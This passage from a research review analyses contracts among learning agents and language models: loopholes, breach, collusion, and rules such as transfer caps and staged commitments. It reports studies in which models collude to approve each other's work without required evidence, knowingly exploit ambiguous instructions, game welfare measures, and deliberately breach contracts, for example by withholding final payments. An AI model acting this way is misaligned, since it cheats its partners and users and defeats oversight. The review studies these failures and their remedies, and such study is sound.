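Sanctions may work less well once collusion has become a habit. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of language models that had learned to approve each other's work without the complete evidence their rules required. A penalty for each such approval had no significant effect when it appeared only as a lower reward. When a message also named the violation, GPT-6-Luna's rate of mutual approval was 19%, compared with 83% without a penalty, but mutual approval still occurred in more than 80% of episodes with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The firms in the Cournot market also received explanations with their sanctions, which may be one reason the rules there worked.

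Cahyono's models had begun to collude because their messages were too short to hold the full evidence. When Cahyono removed the length limit and planted faulty work, the models read the evidence and approved only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

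## Loopholes and breach

Firms in the Cournot market could satisfy the program that policed them and still keep their prices high. Contracts have the same weakness because their terms refer to events that an enforcer can measure, while the signatories care about a benefit that those events usually bring. An agent has found a loophole when it can produce the event without the benefit. Breach is a separate problem that arises only where the enforcer cannot force an agent to do what it agreed to do.

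### Terms that count events

Christoffersen and colleagues wrote the terms of their contracts by hand. The contract in Cleanup, for example, pays up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed, although the other agents want apples. Waste removal is a convenient substitute because the environment can easily count the pieces.

In a hypothetical variant, the cleaner can also add waste. If it dumps 100 pieces into the river and removes them again, it earns 100 × 0.2 = 20. The river is no cleaner than before, and the other agents have lost 20. An apple is worth 1, so this earns more than harvesting if the cleaner can dump and remove more than five pieces in the time it takes to find an apple.

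Several changes to the terms would stop this, but each has a weakness of its own:

| Terms | Earnings from dumping and removing 100 pieces | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for each piece removed | 20 | The cleaner can create its own work |
| 0.2 for each piece by which the total falls | 0 | The cleaner loses pay when someone else pollutes |
| A fixed sum for each time step in which the river is clean enough | 0 | The cleaner earns the same when the river would have stayed clean anyway |
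| 0.2 for each piece removed, minus 0.2 for each piece the cleaner adds | 0 | The enforcer has to know who added each piece |

The contract in Harvest fines an agent up to 10 for eating an apple with fewer than four others within a radius of 5. If 20 apples all lie within that distance of each other, an agent can eat 16 without being fined, because each still has at least four neighbours when the agent takes it. The fine protects only the last four apples, although a larger patch would regrow faster.

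In the traffic game, a car's payment grows with its distance behind the ambulance, so a car can earn more by staying farther back than the ambulance needs. It loses only 1 per time step of delay, so even a modest payment per unit of distance could make the delay worthwhile.

These weaknesses follow from the wording of the terms, and nobody has shown that the trained agents exploited them. Contracts raised welfare in almost every version of these games. Christoffersen and colleagues also note that improving the terms involves a trade-off, because contracts must be flexible enough to reward the right conduct but simple enough for agents to learn which ones to propose and accept.

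### Knowing who deviated

Loopholes do not arise in the main theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues, because a contract can include a fine for any departure from the best plan, including dumping. Such contracts are very large because they need an entry for every combination of actions in every state.

The theorem also has a version in which transfers depend only on the state before and after each step. This works if deviations from the plan are detectable, meaning that the enforcer can tell from the new state whether anyone deviated and who it was. The states that can follow when everyone keeps to the plan must therefore differ from those that can follow when one agent deviates, and the latter must differ according to which agent deviated.

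A contract based only on a shared outcome can fail to give both parties a reason to do their part. Suppose A and B should each clean half of a river, and each saves 1 by not doing so. The river looks equally dirty whichever of them shirks. The contract can transfer some amount f from A to B when the river is dirty. A cleans only if f is at least 1, but B cleans only if B would have to pay A at least 1, so no value of f works for both. If f is 1.5, A has a reason to clean, but B gains 2.5 by shirking, of which 1 is saved effort and 1.5 is A's fine.

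A third signatory could collect fines from both of them. But that agent would profit from a dirty river, and it might pollute the river itself if nobody could tell.

### Gaming rules and instructions

In most documented cases of agents learning to game rules, the agents never negotiated those rules. An early case comes from the AI Economist, a simulated economy published in 2022 in which agents trained by reinforcement learning work and trade while another learner sets their taxes. Some agents learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 50 of income each year and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 50 in each of two years pays 40 in total. If it earns 100 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 25.

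Language models have gamed measures of social welfare too. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes work by Gallego in which models devised policies for social dilemmas and received feedback on several social measures. The feedback made the policies more cooperative, but Gallego also identified two ways to exploit the measures' definitions without improving welfare: manipulating the game's state and bypassing its normal dynamics.

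Neither case shows whether the agent understood the purpose of the rule. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested this directly in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, with instructions instead of contracts. They gave each model a goal, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible, and told it to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" rings. A model that handed over exactly one had found an interpretation that fit the wording of the request and served its own goal.

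Llama-3.1-70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give only one. The Qwen models usually gave more. When asked separately what the user wanted, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini and all the Qwen models always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one. The models that exploited the loophole did so whether they had 10 objects or 10,000, and whether the objects were cheap or expensive, although a person would probably be more generous with paper clips than with sports cars.

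A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", which have two readings. In one card game, a player earned 10 points if its card was diamond-shaped and had a white background or had the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. A black, heart-shaped card with an H earns 10 points on one reading and 90 on the other. The researchers also ran each case with the rewards swapped, so a model that always read the rule the same way would average halfway between the two rewards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the reading that favoured it most often, followed by Gemini and GPT-4o, but none did so consistently. All three could identify the lower score as the one their opponent would want them to get, and they followed the rule at least 93% of the time when it was unambiguous.

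The same experiment with tax laws is harder to interpret because many models thought the government would prefer people to pay less, some of them reasoning that high rates reduce revenue. These models had no reason to think they were defeating the law's purpose. In a third experiment, based on 36 short stories, the models exploited loopholes about as often with a boss as with a subordinate.

Choi and colleagues show that models could recognise a loophole and knowingly use it, but their evidence is about instructions. The models dated from early 2025 or before and had goals that conflicted with the user's. They answered once and faced no consequences. In a negotiation, the other party could insist on a number instead of "some" before signing, or might refuse to deal again with an agent that handed over one ring.

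### Contracts that leave something out

More careful wording cannot close every gap. A contract is incomplete if it does not distinguish situations that call for different actions. The parties may not have foreseen a situation, or may have thought it too unlikely to be worth a clause. They may also be unable to prove to an enforcer that it occurred.

Suppose A can clean the river each week at a cost of 1. Cleaning is worth 7 to B, except in the quarter of weeks when rain clears the river anyway. A contract that requires cleaning every week produces an average surplus of 0.75 × 7 − 1 = 4.25. If A cleaned only in dry weeks, the average surplus would be 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The contract loses an average of 0.25 a week because it has no exception for rain.

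The contract could recover this loss without mentioning rain by letting B order a cleaning for 4 in any week it likes. B would order one only in dry weeks, and each side would gain 3. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued more generally that if the parties can forecast their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, then under some further conditions a contract can do as well as one that describes every situation. Other economists, including Oliver Hart and John Moore, disputed whether such commitments are realistic.

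Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, establish a limit on what incomplete contracts can achieve. They define the cooperation gap as the expected difference between the highest possible welfare and the welfare in the best equilibrium that selfish agents can reach under a given mechanism. A mechanism can be any set of transfers, fines, restrictions or recommendations, as long as it responds the same way to situations it cannot tell apart. They prove that the gap is positive for every mechanism in a class that meets a condition called strict incontractibility.

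The condition requires that, under every mechanism in the class, there is some chance of a situation in which no welfare-maximising outcome is an equilibrium. A positive gap then follows almost immediately, because welfare falls short of the maximum in those situations and can never exceed it in others. The theorem does not apply to the contract that lets B order cleanings, because that contract's best outcome is an equilibrium in both wet and dry weeks.

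The more informative results identify two kinds of contract that do meet the condition. In the first, an agent gains by defecting from the best plan, but the available evidence looks the same whether or not the agent defects. Any payment based on that evidence is also the same, so it cannot change what the agent prefers. In the second, the enforcer can see the defection but cannot impose a large enough penalty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the earlier sections, for example, defecting gains a player 1, so a cap of 0.8 on fines would be too low to deter it.

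The theorem is therefore compatible with Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that transfers can be large and can depend on any relevant conduct. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* also words the claim cautiously in its conference abstract, referring to a loss that "no common mechanism can eliminate".

### Hidden effort in an enforced contract

Huang and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence of agents working around the terms of a contract. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses high or low effort as well as whether to cooperate. A contract can depend on cooperation but not on effort. The table applies their formula to a game in which mutual cooperation originally gave each player 20 and mutual defection gave each 8. Both players cooperate in every row.

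| A's effort | B's effort | A's reward | B's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Low | High | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Low | Low | 14 | 14 | 28 |

If both work hard, either can gain 2 by slacking without violating the contract. But if one slacks, the other still does better by working hard, so rational players would lose only 1 point of the possible 36.

Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, played such games against copies of themselves. In one condition, they negotiated an unenforced contract in ordinary language. In another, a coding model turned the agreement into a program that the environment ran. The table shows how often both players cooperated with high effort in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

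| Instruction to the models | No contract | Unenforced contract | Contract run as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

With the selfish instruction and a contract run as code, the models cooperated 82% of the time but reached the best outcome only about half as often. Most of the difference came from low effort, which the contract did not cover. In a similar version of the Stag Hunt, they cooperated 98% of the time but reached the best outcome in only 32% of games. The best-outcome rates exaggerate the loss, because a game in which one player slacks counts as a complete failure. The selfish models earned 63% of the group-minded models' payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 87% in the Stag Hunt.

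Huang and colleagues conclude that mechanisms need help from prosocial agents, which give weight to others' rewards as well as their own. In the example above, an agent that maximised its own reward plus at least twice the total would have no reason to slack, since slacking earns it 2 and lowers the total by 1. The bottom row of the table is weak evidence for this remedy because the researchers told the models to maximise the same quantity that the researchers then measured. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that one selfish agent can exploit a prosocial group.

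More surprisingly, the models in the middle row, which received neither instruction, usually chose high effort after negotiating a contract, even when nothing enforced it. Telling the models to be selfish caused most of the large gap that remained under enforced contracts.

### How often language models breach

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues studied breach with ContractSim, the benchmark used for the catering contracts in earlier sections. A customer with a budget of $200 orders pizza, pasta and soup from a supplier that makes them from three ingredients. The contract runs for 11 weeks, with payments in odd-numbered weeks and deliveries in even-numbered weeks. In the hardest environments, ingredient prices can double or triple, up to half of an order may fail to arrive, and some stock spoils.

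Sajja and colleagues translate each contract into a test C that equals 1 if the course of events satisfies the terms and 0 if it does not. Two players' policies comply if

P(C = 1) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε, the tolerated chance of failure, is 5%. When reporting breach, though, the researchers count every game in which a player violated the terms, for whatever reason. They compare the models with a reference player that computes a compliant plan, follows it as long as its partner complies, and stops performing once its partner has breached.

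The benchmark tests negotiation and performance separately. In the first part, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing, three times in each of six environments, and reached agreement in 159 of the 162 negotiations. Most contracts were good when nothing was uncertain, but 15.1% of agreements left a party worse off than no deal. Breach did not cause these losses, because the researchers valued each contract on the assumption that both sides would try to comply. The losses were concentrated in the two environments with the most uncertainty. In one of them, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

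The second part consisted of 4,860 games in which players carried out 180 contracts that the researchers had generated. Poor negotiation therefore could not distort the results, but the models had not agreed to the terms themselves. The table shows how the models did against the reference player, and how the reference player did in their place.

| Player | Payoff as customer | Payments made as agreed | Profit as supplier | Games with a breach as supplier |
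|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 347.1 | 94.4% | 53.9 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 355.8 | 91.9% | 40.7 | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 366.1 | 83.1% | 54.7 | 28.9% |
| Reference player | 343.8 | 100% | 49.0 | 2.8% |

Breach rates ranged from 16% for Gemini as supplier to 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol as customer. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the food, which fits its record of making about 83% of payments, or five out of six, as agreed.

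Models breached about as often when a careful supplier could meet the terms 95% of the time as when it could meet them only 55% of the time. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, 94% of customers' breaches appeared deliberate, but only 56% of suppliers' did. One Claude supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then decided stopping was cheaper. Gemini as supplier breached more often than the reference player yet earned less, so some of its breaches were probably mistakes.

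All three models were instructed to maximise their own payoff. Breach fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when added instructions told them to avoid violating the contract unilaterally, or warned them that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they did. Customers' payoffs then dropped towards the reference player's payoff, and suppliers' profits fell well below it. The warning about future contracts was only a sentence in the prompt, so this result does not show how the models would respond to a partner that really could refuse to deal with them again.

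### Comparing the remedies

Contingency clauses state what happens if something goes wrong. ContractSim supports clauses that let a supplier make up a shortfall in the next delivery, substitute other dishes, or accept a lower payment. Sajja and colleagues calculate that such clauses can make contracts more valuable without making them less reliable. But the models negotiated no such clauses under the standard prompt. When a prompt suggested them, the models added clauses that did little to make the contracts easier to satisfy. The models also did not breach less often when the ready-made contracts contained such clauses. The clauses help a supplier that cannot deliver, but these models often chose not to deliver when they could.

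A contingency clause can also create a loophole. Suppose a contract sets a price of $6 for a pizza and lets the customer deduct $6 for each one missing. In a week when the ingredients cost $8 per pizza, the supplier saves $2 on every pizza it deliberately leaves out. If the customer values a pizza at $12, they lose $6 each time, even though the supplier has complied with the contract.

When a contract runs as a program, agents cannot breach the terms that the program controls. In a fishing simulation by Huang and colleagues, agents agreed on limits to their catches, and code cut any larger catch down to the limit. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds, compared with 39% when nothing enforced it. But the agents often set the limits too low, and they renegotiated clearly inefficient contracts in only 12% of rounds. When the fish stock was predictable, they caught less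 under enforced contracts than with no contract, but more under unenforced contracts. Programs had worked better than natural-language contracts in the game of coloured tiles, so the advantage of enforcement depends on how good the terms are. A program may also fail to match the agreement it came from, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

A judge can consider the purpose of the terms as well as their wording. It could refuse to pay an agent for removing waste that the agent had dumped, if it had evidence of the dumping. But using a judge can be expensive. Ng and Shen ran a simulated market in which 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods for 200 rounds. Some programs that always cheated joined from round 51. In one condition, a victim could pay a fee of 1 to file a complaint, and received 3 if the adjudicator upheld it. A trader who had lost one unit of a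 good worth 3 would still be down 1 after winning. Few victims complained, and honest traders earned a total of 852 points each on average, compared with 1,209 when traders could only talk to each other.

The market also tested contracts with a fixed penalty of 6 for breach. Signatories breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, or 21.3%. The programs designed to cheat may account for many of these breaches, but Ng and Shen do not report theirs separately. A fixed penalty is too small to deter breach of large contracts. An agent that has promised three units might exchange them elsewhere for goods worth 9, lose 6 to the penalty and still gain 3. Honest traders averaged 1,130 points with contracts, slightly less than with communication alone, partly because contracts slowed trade. Each condition ran only once, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

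An agent that uses conditional compliance, as the reference player in ContractSim does, meets its obligations until its partner breaches, then stops. This needs no enforcer and gives the partner a reason to comply early in the contract, when it still has a lot to lose. The strategy cannot deter a customer from withholding the last payment, because the supplier has nothing left to withhold. Moving that payment before the last delivery would give the supplier the same opportunity. The parties can reduce the temptation by keeping the final step small.

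The prospect of further contracts can deter a late breach. Sajja and colleagues prove that two players can sustain compliance if their discount factor δ satisfies

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where R is a player's payoff from a contract that both honour, T is its payoff from breaching while the other complies, and P is its payoff once both have stopped cooperating. If these are 10, 12 and 0, δ has to be only about 0.17. The proof assumes that the players expect to meet indefinitely, that they always detect a breach, and that they never cooperate again after one.

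A partner who could foresee a breach might also refuse to sign. The risk of refusal deters large breaches but not small ones. If the supplier would gain 10 from a contract and the customer plans to withhold 4 at the end, the supplier still gains 6 by signing.

In Ng and Shen's market, the most successful mechanism removed the opportunity for breach. Two traders could hand their exchange to a mediator, which carried out both sides together, so neither could take the other's goods without delivering its own. Honest traders averaged 1,556 points under this system. The catering contracts could not work this way, because the supplier needs weeks to deliver and one side always has to perform first.

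## Contract rules that limit exploitation

A mediator that carries out both sides of an exchange prevents breach, but the terms can still unfairly favor one party. Designers can limit this and other misuses by restricting who may propose a contract, how much it may transfer and whose consent it needs.

### Caps on transfers

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine of 1.5, the proposer can take the whole surplus by charging a signing fee of 1. If the rules cap the fee at a lower amount f, the acceptor gets −1 − f and the proposer gets −1 + f. With a cap of 0.25, they get −1.25 and −0.75. Both still cooperate, so the cap does not reduce welfare.

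The cap can be harmful when the proposer makes a threat. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the acceptor expects −5 if it refuses. The cap prevents the proposer from charging a fee of 4, but the proposer can instead offer a contract that fines only the acceptor for defecting. The acceptor then cooperates while the proposer defects.

| Situation | Conduct under the contract | Proposer | Acceptor | Welfare |
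|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, fee capped at 0.25 | Both cooperate | −0.75 | −1.25 | −2 |
| Threat, no cap | Both cooperate | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Threat, fee capped at 0.25 | Only the acceptor cooperates | 0.25 | −3.25 | −3 |

The cap still helps the acceptor, but welfare falls by 1 because the proposer now profits from bad conduct instead of from a payment. Requiring the same fines for both players would prevent this.

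A cap on fines and other conditional payments is riskier because these payments create the incentive to cooperate. The welfare theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues assumes that contracts can transfer up to R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward an agent can gain or lose in one step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this is 100 times R. Much smaller transfers are enough in many games, but a designer who doesn't know the agents' rewards can easily set the cap too low.

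In the ambulance example, three cars each lose 5 by giving way, and the ambulance saves 1,000. If the rules cap the payment at 4 per car, no selfish car gives way, and the agents lose a surplus of 985. A cap of 50 per car would allow the deal and stop the cars from jointly demanding almost 1,000. If the ambulance made the offer, a cap would not help the cars, because the contract would be one-sided when the payment was too small, so they would need a minimum payment instead.

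Banning reward transfers may do learners little harm when all agents can gain without them. Zhu and colleagues found that agents that could only commit to actions did better than agents trained with contracts that transfer reward.

Caps can also block harmful contracts. In the earlier market with three prices, sellers need a fine above 2 to keep prices high, so capping fines at 1.5 would prevent that contract and still allow the fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A cap on total pay would limit what a cleaner could earn by dumping waste and then removing it. But a cap that blocks one harmful contract may allow another with smaller payments.

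### A right to cancel all commitments

Geffner and colleagues use the following game to show how a right to cancel can protect a player from another player's promises. The table lists player 1's reward first.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Without promises, rational players both choose A. Their total payoff would be higher if both chose B, but player 1 would have to compensate player 2. If player 1 can bind itself without player 2's consent, it only has to promise player 2 slightly more than 1 if both choose B. Player 2 then does best by choosing B if it expects player 1 to choose B. As a result, player 2 gets just over −2, instead of the 0 it would have got without the promise.

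If either player can cancel all the promises before play, as in the earlier version of Chicken with a veto, player 2 can return to the original game and get 0. Geffner and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which player 1 promises to pay 6 if both choose B, nobody cancels, and the players get 4 and 3. In any finite game, the same method can produce any division of the highest possible welfare that leaves everyone better off than in some equilibrium of the original game.

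The right to cancel does not guarantee a fair division. If player 1 promised only 4, player 2 would get 1, which is better than 0. But in the equilibrium, both players vote to cancel any promise other than 6, so a promise of 4 would be cancelled. One vote is enough to cancel, so neither player can change the result alone. The same reasoning supports an equilibrium that gives player 2 only 0.1, or one in which the players cancel everything.

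The right also does not stop harm that requires no commitment, such as pollution that is profitable in itself. It does not undo what an agent did to improve its fallback value before the vote.

Requiring unanimous consent can also block good contracts while agents are still learning. If each of seven acceptors independently refuses a good contract 5% of the time, the contract passes only 70% of the time. With two acceptors, it passes 90% of the time. This helps explain why Christoffersen and colleagues counted only two acceptors' votes during training. Majority voting, which they leave for future research, would reduce the effect of mistaken refusals, but a majority could approve a contract that takes reward from everyone else.

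### Commitments in small stages

Geffner and colleagues' main proposal does not need a right to cancel. It limits how much the players can promise at once:

1. Each player promises payments that depend on the outcome of the game. For any one outcome, a player's new promises cannot exceed a fixed cap. The player can promise to pay others or to burn its own reward.
2. The promises become public and binding, and they change the rewards of the game.
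3. The players vote on whether to hold another round of promises. If all agree, they return to the first step.
4. Otherwise, they play the game with every promise made so far in force.

In the example, the cap is 1. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises to pay player 2 another 1 if both choose B.

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's reward if both choose B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
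| Player 2's reward if both choose B | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After the sixth round, the players stop, choose B and get 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan earlier, both stop and choose A, and each gets 0.

This punishment works only if both players choosing A remains an equilibrium. At first, a player who switches from A to B alone gets −2 instead of 0. A player who wants to remove this equilibrium has only one round to do so, because the other player then votes to stop. With a cap of 1, player 1 can promise to burn 1 if both choose A, which lowers its own reward to −1. That is still better than −2, so player 1 would choose A if player 2 did.

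A cap of 3 would be too high. Player 1 could promise to burn 3 if both choose A, and to pay 1.5 to player 2 if both choose B. Player 1 would then prefer B whatever player 2 did, and player 2's best response would also be B. Player 1 would get 8.5 and player 2 would get −1.5, and player 2 could no longer return to 0.

Geffner and colleagues prove a result for any non-degenerate Nash equilibrium of a finite game. If a division of the highest possible welfare gives every player strictly more than that equilibrium does, then for some positive cap, the staged procedure has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces exactly that division. The proof assumes that the players know all the rewards.

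An equilibrium is non-degenerate if small changes in the rewards cannot remove it. Every action a player does not use must be strictly worse for that player than the actions they use. If the players randomise, small changes in the rewards must also shift their probabilities only slightly.

One counterexample shows why this condition matters. In one equilibrium, both players get 5, but player 1 could switch to another action and still get 5. Player 1 can remove this equilibrium, however small the cap, by promising to burn a little of its reward at that outcome. A second small promise stops player 2 from undoing the first. Player 1 then gets at least 9, and player 2 gets about 2. If the equilibrium had given each player 5.5, a cap below 0.25 would have prevented this.

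A second theorem covers players who can only burn reward. Tewolde and colleagues note that reward often cannot move between agents, for example because an item is worth less to the recipient. With burning alone, the staged procedure can still reach any outcome that is better for every player than the original equilibrium. Burning would not help in the example with 10 and −3, because player 2 needs a payment.

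### From equilibrium to learned behaviour

The theorem shows that good outcomes are possible, but not that agents will find them. Geffner and colleagues discuss three concerns: the procedure may be too complicated for agents to discover, agents may disagree about how to divide the gains, and the promises may create new inefficient equilibria. They respond that designers can give agents explicit instructions and set a default division, such as an equal split. They also argue that any new inefficient equilibria would be close to the original ones, because a player can end the promises after the first round.

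These answers are more convincing for agents that follow instructions than for agents that learn by trial and error. In the example, the players need five unanimous votes to continue, and two agents that vote at random would get through all five about once in 1,000 attempts. They could learn to stop earlier, but player 1 might then stop after two rounds, when both choosing B gives 8 to player 1 and −1 to player 2. Player 2 is supposed to punish this by choosing A. But if player 1 always chooses B, a naive learner as player 2 gets −1 from B and −2 from A, so it learns not to punish.

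The procedure could also take too many rounds. Reducing the cap to 0.1 would increase the number in the example from 6 to 60. The general proof does not give a practical value for the cap, and Geffner and colleagues expect a cap derived from the proof to be far smaller than most games need. They also leave open whether the procedure works when players have private information.

They did not train any agents, but a related experiment gives reason for caution. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) simulates countries that make binding commitments conditional on one another's. In theory, rational countries should cooperate from the start, but neural-network learners did not do so in a simple environment. The paper suggests that the learning algorithm was inadequate. Changing the mechanism and temporarily altering the rewards during training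 tended to increase cooperation.

### Fair shares for different agents

Designers who control the proposer can change its objective. Tłuczek and colleagues trained a proposer, called the principal, to offer the same linear contract to two agents with different, hidden skill levels. At each step, the principal chose what share of their output the agents would keep, from 0 to 100%. The agents could refuse the contract, and they never had to pay the principal, so it could not charge a signing fee.

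In one version, the principal maximised its profit minus a penalty proportional to the variance in wealth among the principal and the two agents. The paper compared this with a principal that maximised only profit, and with a fixed rule that gave the agents two thirds of their output. With equally skilled agents, the fixed rule would give each party about a third.

The experiments used a version of the Coin Game and a more complex economy, Gather-Trade-Build, in which agents collect resources, trade and build houses. The table shows averages over five training runs.

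| Principal | Coin Game: total wealth | Coin Game: poorest party | Gather-Trade-Build: total wealth | Gather-Trade-Build: poorest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 3.4 | −0.2 | 134.5 | 17.7 |
| Always pays two thirds | 45.5 | 11.2 | 180.7 | 38.3 |
| Penalty for inequality, best setting | 45.5 | 14.7 | 306.4 | 75.5 |
| Penalty for inequality, two other settings | 44.6 and 44.7 | 13.3 and 14.1 | 152.3 and 173.7 | 33.1 and 32.4 |

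In the Coin Game, the profit-maximising principal destroyed most of the wealth it could have shared in. Unlike an ideal proposer, it could offer only a share of output. Tłuczek and colleagues note that agents that receive almost no reward also have little reason to explore and improve.

The penalty made wealth more equal in the Coin Game without lowering the total. The evidence from Gather-Trade-Build is weaker. Only one of the three settings beat the fixed two-thirds rule, and its results varied widely between training runs. The other two did worse than the fixed rule.

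A fixed share also rules out free-fall contracts, though low swap regret would protect a learner from them anyway. Ruling them out would have lowered welfare in the earlier 300-round example.

For this method to work, the principal has to learn more slowly than the agents during training, or it could cut their share to zero before they learn to refuse. Its objective also has to give some weight to profit, because a principal trained only for equality could offer terms that everyone refuses, leaving all parties equally poor. The researchers leave the problem of agents that deliberately game the contracts for future work.

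### Searching for better contracts

A designer can have an algorithm try many contracts and train agents under each one, instead of writing a contract by hand. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a version of Cleanup with five harvesters. The algorithm chose how many cleaners to recruit, up to five, and how heavily to tax the harvesters to pay them. It looked for the design with the highest total return, provided that harvesters did at least as well as without the contract and cleaners earned at least 0.

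Each test required a new round of training, so the algorithm used earlier results to choose the next design. It tested 20 designs in each of five runs. The best design recruited all five cleaners and set the tax at 0.04. Each harvester's return rose from 30.27 to 49.96, while each cleaner got 0.28.

The search therefore found a one-sided contract. If a cleaner's fallback value is 0, the five cleaners received about 1.4% of the combined gain. Their share was small because the search's objective counted only the total return once everyone had their minimum. An equal split would have given each of the ten agents about 10. The designers could have raised the cleaners' minimum, but a higher tax might have changed how the harvesters behaved. They could also have added a minimum for outsiders.

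Training agents under each design might also expose loopholes. If cleaners learned to dump waste for pay, the total return would probably fall, and the algorithm would avoid that design. But this would catch only loopholes the agents found during training.

Other automated methods also need explicit protection for the weaker party. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) computes agents' equilibrium responses instead of training the agents. It rules out negative payments to agents, but evaluates designs by how much they increase the principal's reward.

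*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) analyses a principal that first learns which payments change an agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer it. If the agent learns well enough and explores, the average welfare loss approaches zero over time. But a selfish principal that has found the smallest effective payment has no reason to pay more. During the first phase, the agent might also act as if it needed a larger payment than it does.

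### Changing who proposes

Another option is to choose one proposer at random at the start and let nobody else propose. The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues still applies, so welfare is as high as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 0 if it proposes and −2 if it accepts, so each player averages −1. Each contract is still one-sided, so this rule helps agents that meet often more than agents that meet once.

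Drawing the proposer at random also makes threats less profitable. Suppose only player A can threaten the 3 points of extra damage. When A proposes, A gets 3 and B gets −5. When B proposes, A gets −2 and B gets 0. A's average reward is 0.5, compared with −1 if it could not make threats. The threat therefore gains A 1.5 on average, instead of the 3 it would gain if A always proposed.

The rules could also let the acceptor make a counteroffer. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes Ariel Rubinstein's standard model, in which two players take turns making offers and each refusal multiplies the surplus by a factor δ. In equilibrium, the first proposer gets a share of 1/(1 + δ), or about 53% when δ is 0.9. The split can be less equal if one player is more impatient. When the proposer's factor is 0.9 and the acceptor's is 0.5, the proposer gets about 91%. Ideal players lose no welfare because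 they agree on the first offer. But when several agents can make contracts during a longer game, the earlier problem of wasteful contracts can return.

*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested alternating roles with two Q-learners, which are simple learning agents. They took turns as proposer in the ultimatum game, where the proposer offers the other player a share of a fixed sum and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Each learner could offer 30%, 50% or 80%, and chose its minimum acceptable share from the same three values.

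When the agents learned slowly and gave future rewards a high weight, they mostly settled on equal splits. Otherwise, they usually settled on the low offer. Responders sometimes gave up a deal by demanding half, which could teach proposers to offer more. The results were similar with randomly assigned or fixed roles, so alternating the roles does not explain the equal splits.

The information available to the proposer mattered more. In these experiments, it saw the responder's previous minimum. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) describes a version in which the proposer sees only its own last offer, and equal splits disappeared unless responders received a strong enough extra reward for fairness. Wyse and colleagues found that a language model demanded less when it could not see its partner's position, which seems to conflict with this result.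 But the two proposers learned different things about their partners. The Q-learner learned how much its partner would insist on, which strengthens the acceptor. The language model learned how much its partner needed help, which does not.

Deep reinforcement learning agents have also bargained with randomly chosen proposers. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the proposer chooses a team and divides a reward among its members, who must all agree. If someone refuses, the game either ends with no reward for anyone or continues with a new random proposer. *Fair collaborative vehicle routing* (2023) uses a similar procedure for delivery companies. In both cases, agents outside the proposed team have no vote, so choosing the proposer at random does not protect them from being left out.

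### Rules compared by type of misuse

In the table, "proved" means that a theorem or calculation shows that the rule limits the misuse among rational players. "Observed" means that experiments with trained agents showed that the rule limits the misuse. "Untested" means that the rule might help, but there is neither kind of evidence. A dash means that the rule does not address the misuse.

| Rule | One-sided contract | Extortion | Profit from error | Harm to outsiders | Loophole |
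|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on transfers | Proved in an example | Proved in an example | Untested | Proved in an example | Untested |
| Right to cancel all commitments | – | Proved for threats that need a commitment | – | – | – |
| Staged commitments | – | Proved for non-degenerate equilibria | Untested | – | – |
| Penalty for inequality in the proposer's objective | Observed | Untested | Untested | – | – |
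| Fixed share of output | Observed | – | Proved for free-fall contracts | – | – |
| Automated search with higher minimum rewards | Untested | – | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| One randomly chosen proposer | Proved on average | Proved in an example | – | – | – |
| Alternating offers | Proved for patient players | Untested | Untested | – | – |
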